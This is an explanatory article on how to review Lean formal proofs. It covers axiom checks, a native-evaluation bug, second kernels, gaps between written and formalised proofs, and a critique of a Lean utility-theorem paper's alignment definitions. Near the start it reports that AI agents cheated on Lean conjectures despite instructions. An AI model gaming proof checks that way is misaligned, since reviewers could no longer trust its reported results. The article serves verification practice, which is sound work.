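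**Which axioms does the proof use?** Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that the list also reveals any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof. This check matters because AI models sometimes cheat. According to The Next Web, DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean and found that 14 percent cheated despite instructions not to.

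A proof's axioms can also reveal that it relies on less trustworthy parts of Lean. One such part is *native evaluation*, which runs a calculation as compiled code instead of having the kernel check it, and which adds an axiom of its own. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in native evaluation. A piece of text was empty according to Lean's ordinary evaluator but contained words according to native evaluation, and the security firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and fixed the remaining mismatch within five days.

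The list doesn't include conditions written into the theorem itself, so the reviewer must read the statement to find them. Mayer makes this easy by saying which results from other papers the formal proofs take as hypotheses.

**Does a second kernel accept the proof?** Using a second kernel guards against bugs like the 2026 one in Lean's kernel, which let users prove something false. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that users can export a proof and check it with a separate program, even on another machine. An independently written kernel is unlikely to have the same bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

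Comparator, a tool available through Lean's package index, Reservoir, automates much of this work. The reviewer puts the statement in one file and the supposed proof in another, then lists the permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the second file proves that exact statement using only those axioms, optionally with a second kernel. The reviewer still has to check that the first file states the right theorem.

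Errors are most likely to survive in that remaining task. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. The newest version of Lean no longer compiled two of them, and it listed an extra axiom for eight theorems that nobody had edited. But the most frequent problem was in the accompanying text, where thirteen statements overstated what the files proved.

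### When the written proof differs from the checked one

A formal proof can establish the right theorem without following the argument in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found differences between the formal and written versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can break down in finite time.

One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5. Because it assumes more, it doesn't establish the written lemma. The two proofs also estimate slightly different infinite sums, both of which converge. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a different argument to prove a different bound on the effect of pressure.

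The dispute is about whether the written proof matches the one checked in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, but they object to treating the Lean check as evidence that it is.

In one example, ChatGPT was given a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The fact that Lean accepts this proof is no evidence that the original argument was correct.

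Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder in general than the halting problem, because a translator must resolve ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language. Their result is about arbitrary texts, though. In this case, an OpenAI model they used found the discrepancy in the derivatives in under four minutes.

Researchers are developing ways to make formal proofs follow written ones. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) require each intermediate lemma to appear in Lean with a matching statement, and the main proof to use those lemmas where the original does. They forbid replacing the whole argument with a different one or adding assumptions. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) introduces a system that tests formal versions of Euclid's proofs against five conditions. The system found errors in some arguments written by humans and by AI. The conditions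 are necessary but not sufficient, and a person or language model still has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

How much a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants to use. A reader who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to reuse the lemma about derivatives should use the Lean version or check the written proof separately. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman adds that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority, however reliable, and doesn't replace understanding the argument. Understanding is especially important for a safety guarantee, because engineers need to know which assumptions will cause trouble if they fail.

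### A test case: the utility theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a version in Lean and describes it as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, among other applications. (This is Jingyuan Li, not the Jiawei Li of the debate papers.)

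The four conditions are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Continuity normally requires that if the agent strictly prefers lottery p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

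Li changes the continuity condition so that q may tie with p or r, as long as p is strictly better than r. Li calls this version more precise, but it conflicts with the independence condition even in the smallest example. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to an orange. Let p and q both be the apple, and r the orange. Continuity now requires some gamble between the apple and the orange to be strictly better than a guaranteed apple. But Li also proves, from independence, that a guaranteed apple is strictly better than every such gamble.

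These requirements contradict each other for any agent that prefers one lottery to another, so only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries can meet the printed conditions. For them the theorem is true and takes two lines to prove, because a utility of 0 for every outcome represents their preferences. But it is nearly vacuous, since it excludes every agent that the original theorem was meant to describe. The original isn't affected, and requiring both preferences to be strict and treating ties separately is enough to fix the printed version.

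The fault is in the theorem's statement, so looking for gaps in the proof would not expose it, and neither would compiling the code, listing its axioms or running a second kernel. Li's appendix constructs the utility function in Lean but only outlines the final step, which shows that expected utility matches the agent's preferences. That gap is routine, because the step is in many textbooks.

Some of the results are sound. Li proves that two utility functions that represent the same preferences differ only in scale and starting point. That argument doesn't use the faulty condition, so it still holds once the condition is corrected. The listing also contains a valid proof that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence. Li writes that this experiment checked all the conditions, but the listing covers only independence. Continuity as printed would fail for any agent with a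 preference.

The alignment section consists mostly of definitions. A Lean `structure` called AlignedAIPreferences lists requirements that an aligned AI's preferences should meet, but the listing has no theorem showing that any useful system meets them or that meeting them prevents harm. Two of the requirements are also wrong:

- *Safety.* For every lottery that could lead to a catastrophe, the AI must consider some lottery at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so this is always true, even of an AI that likes catastrophes best.
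- *Deference.* The text says that the AI should follow clear human preferences, but the code reverses them. If people prefer apples to oranges, then apples beat everything that oranges beat, and the code requires the AI to rank oranges at least as high as apples.

As printed, the structure also includes the faulty continuity condition, so an AI qualifies as aligned only if it is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes.

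In the next section of the paper, Li claims to prove that reward models learned from data have rational preferences. In the code, this claim follows the word `axiom`, which tells Lean to accept it without proof. The claim is also false as printed. The code calculates a model's preferences from its utilities by default, but lets anybody substitute other preferences. A model could prefer one particular lottery to another and have no other preferences. If the dataset contains only that comparison, the model meets all the stated conditions, but its preferences are incomplete. Anybody who uses the axiom can therefore derive a contradiction and use it to prove that 0 = 1. If the code always calculated preferences from utilities, the claim would be true whatever the data, but only for the trivial reason that any two numbers can be compared.

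Similarly, the "safety guarantee" in the section on safe exploration is an assumption, because the user must supply it when defining a policy. According to the heading, regret is bounded, but the listing doesn't define regret.

Finally, Li describes code meant to extract utilities from an investor's preferences. A comment in the listing gives sample outputs of 0.85 for Apple shares and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the function that should calculate them is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. To support the claim about alignment, Li would need to correct the definition so that harmful systems don't meet it, and prove that some useful system does.
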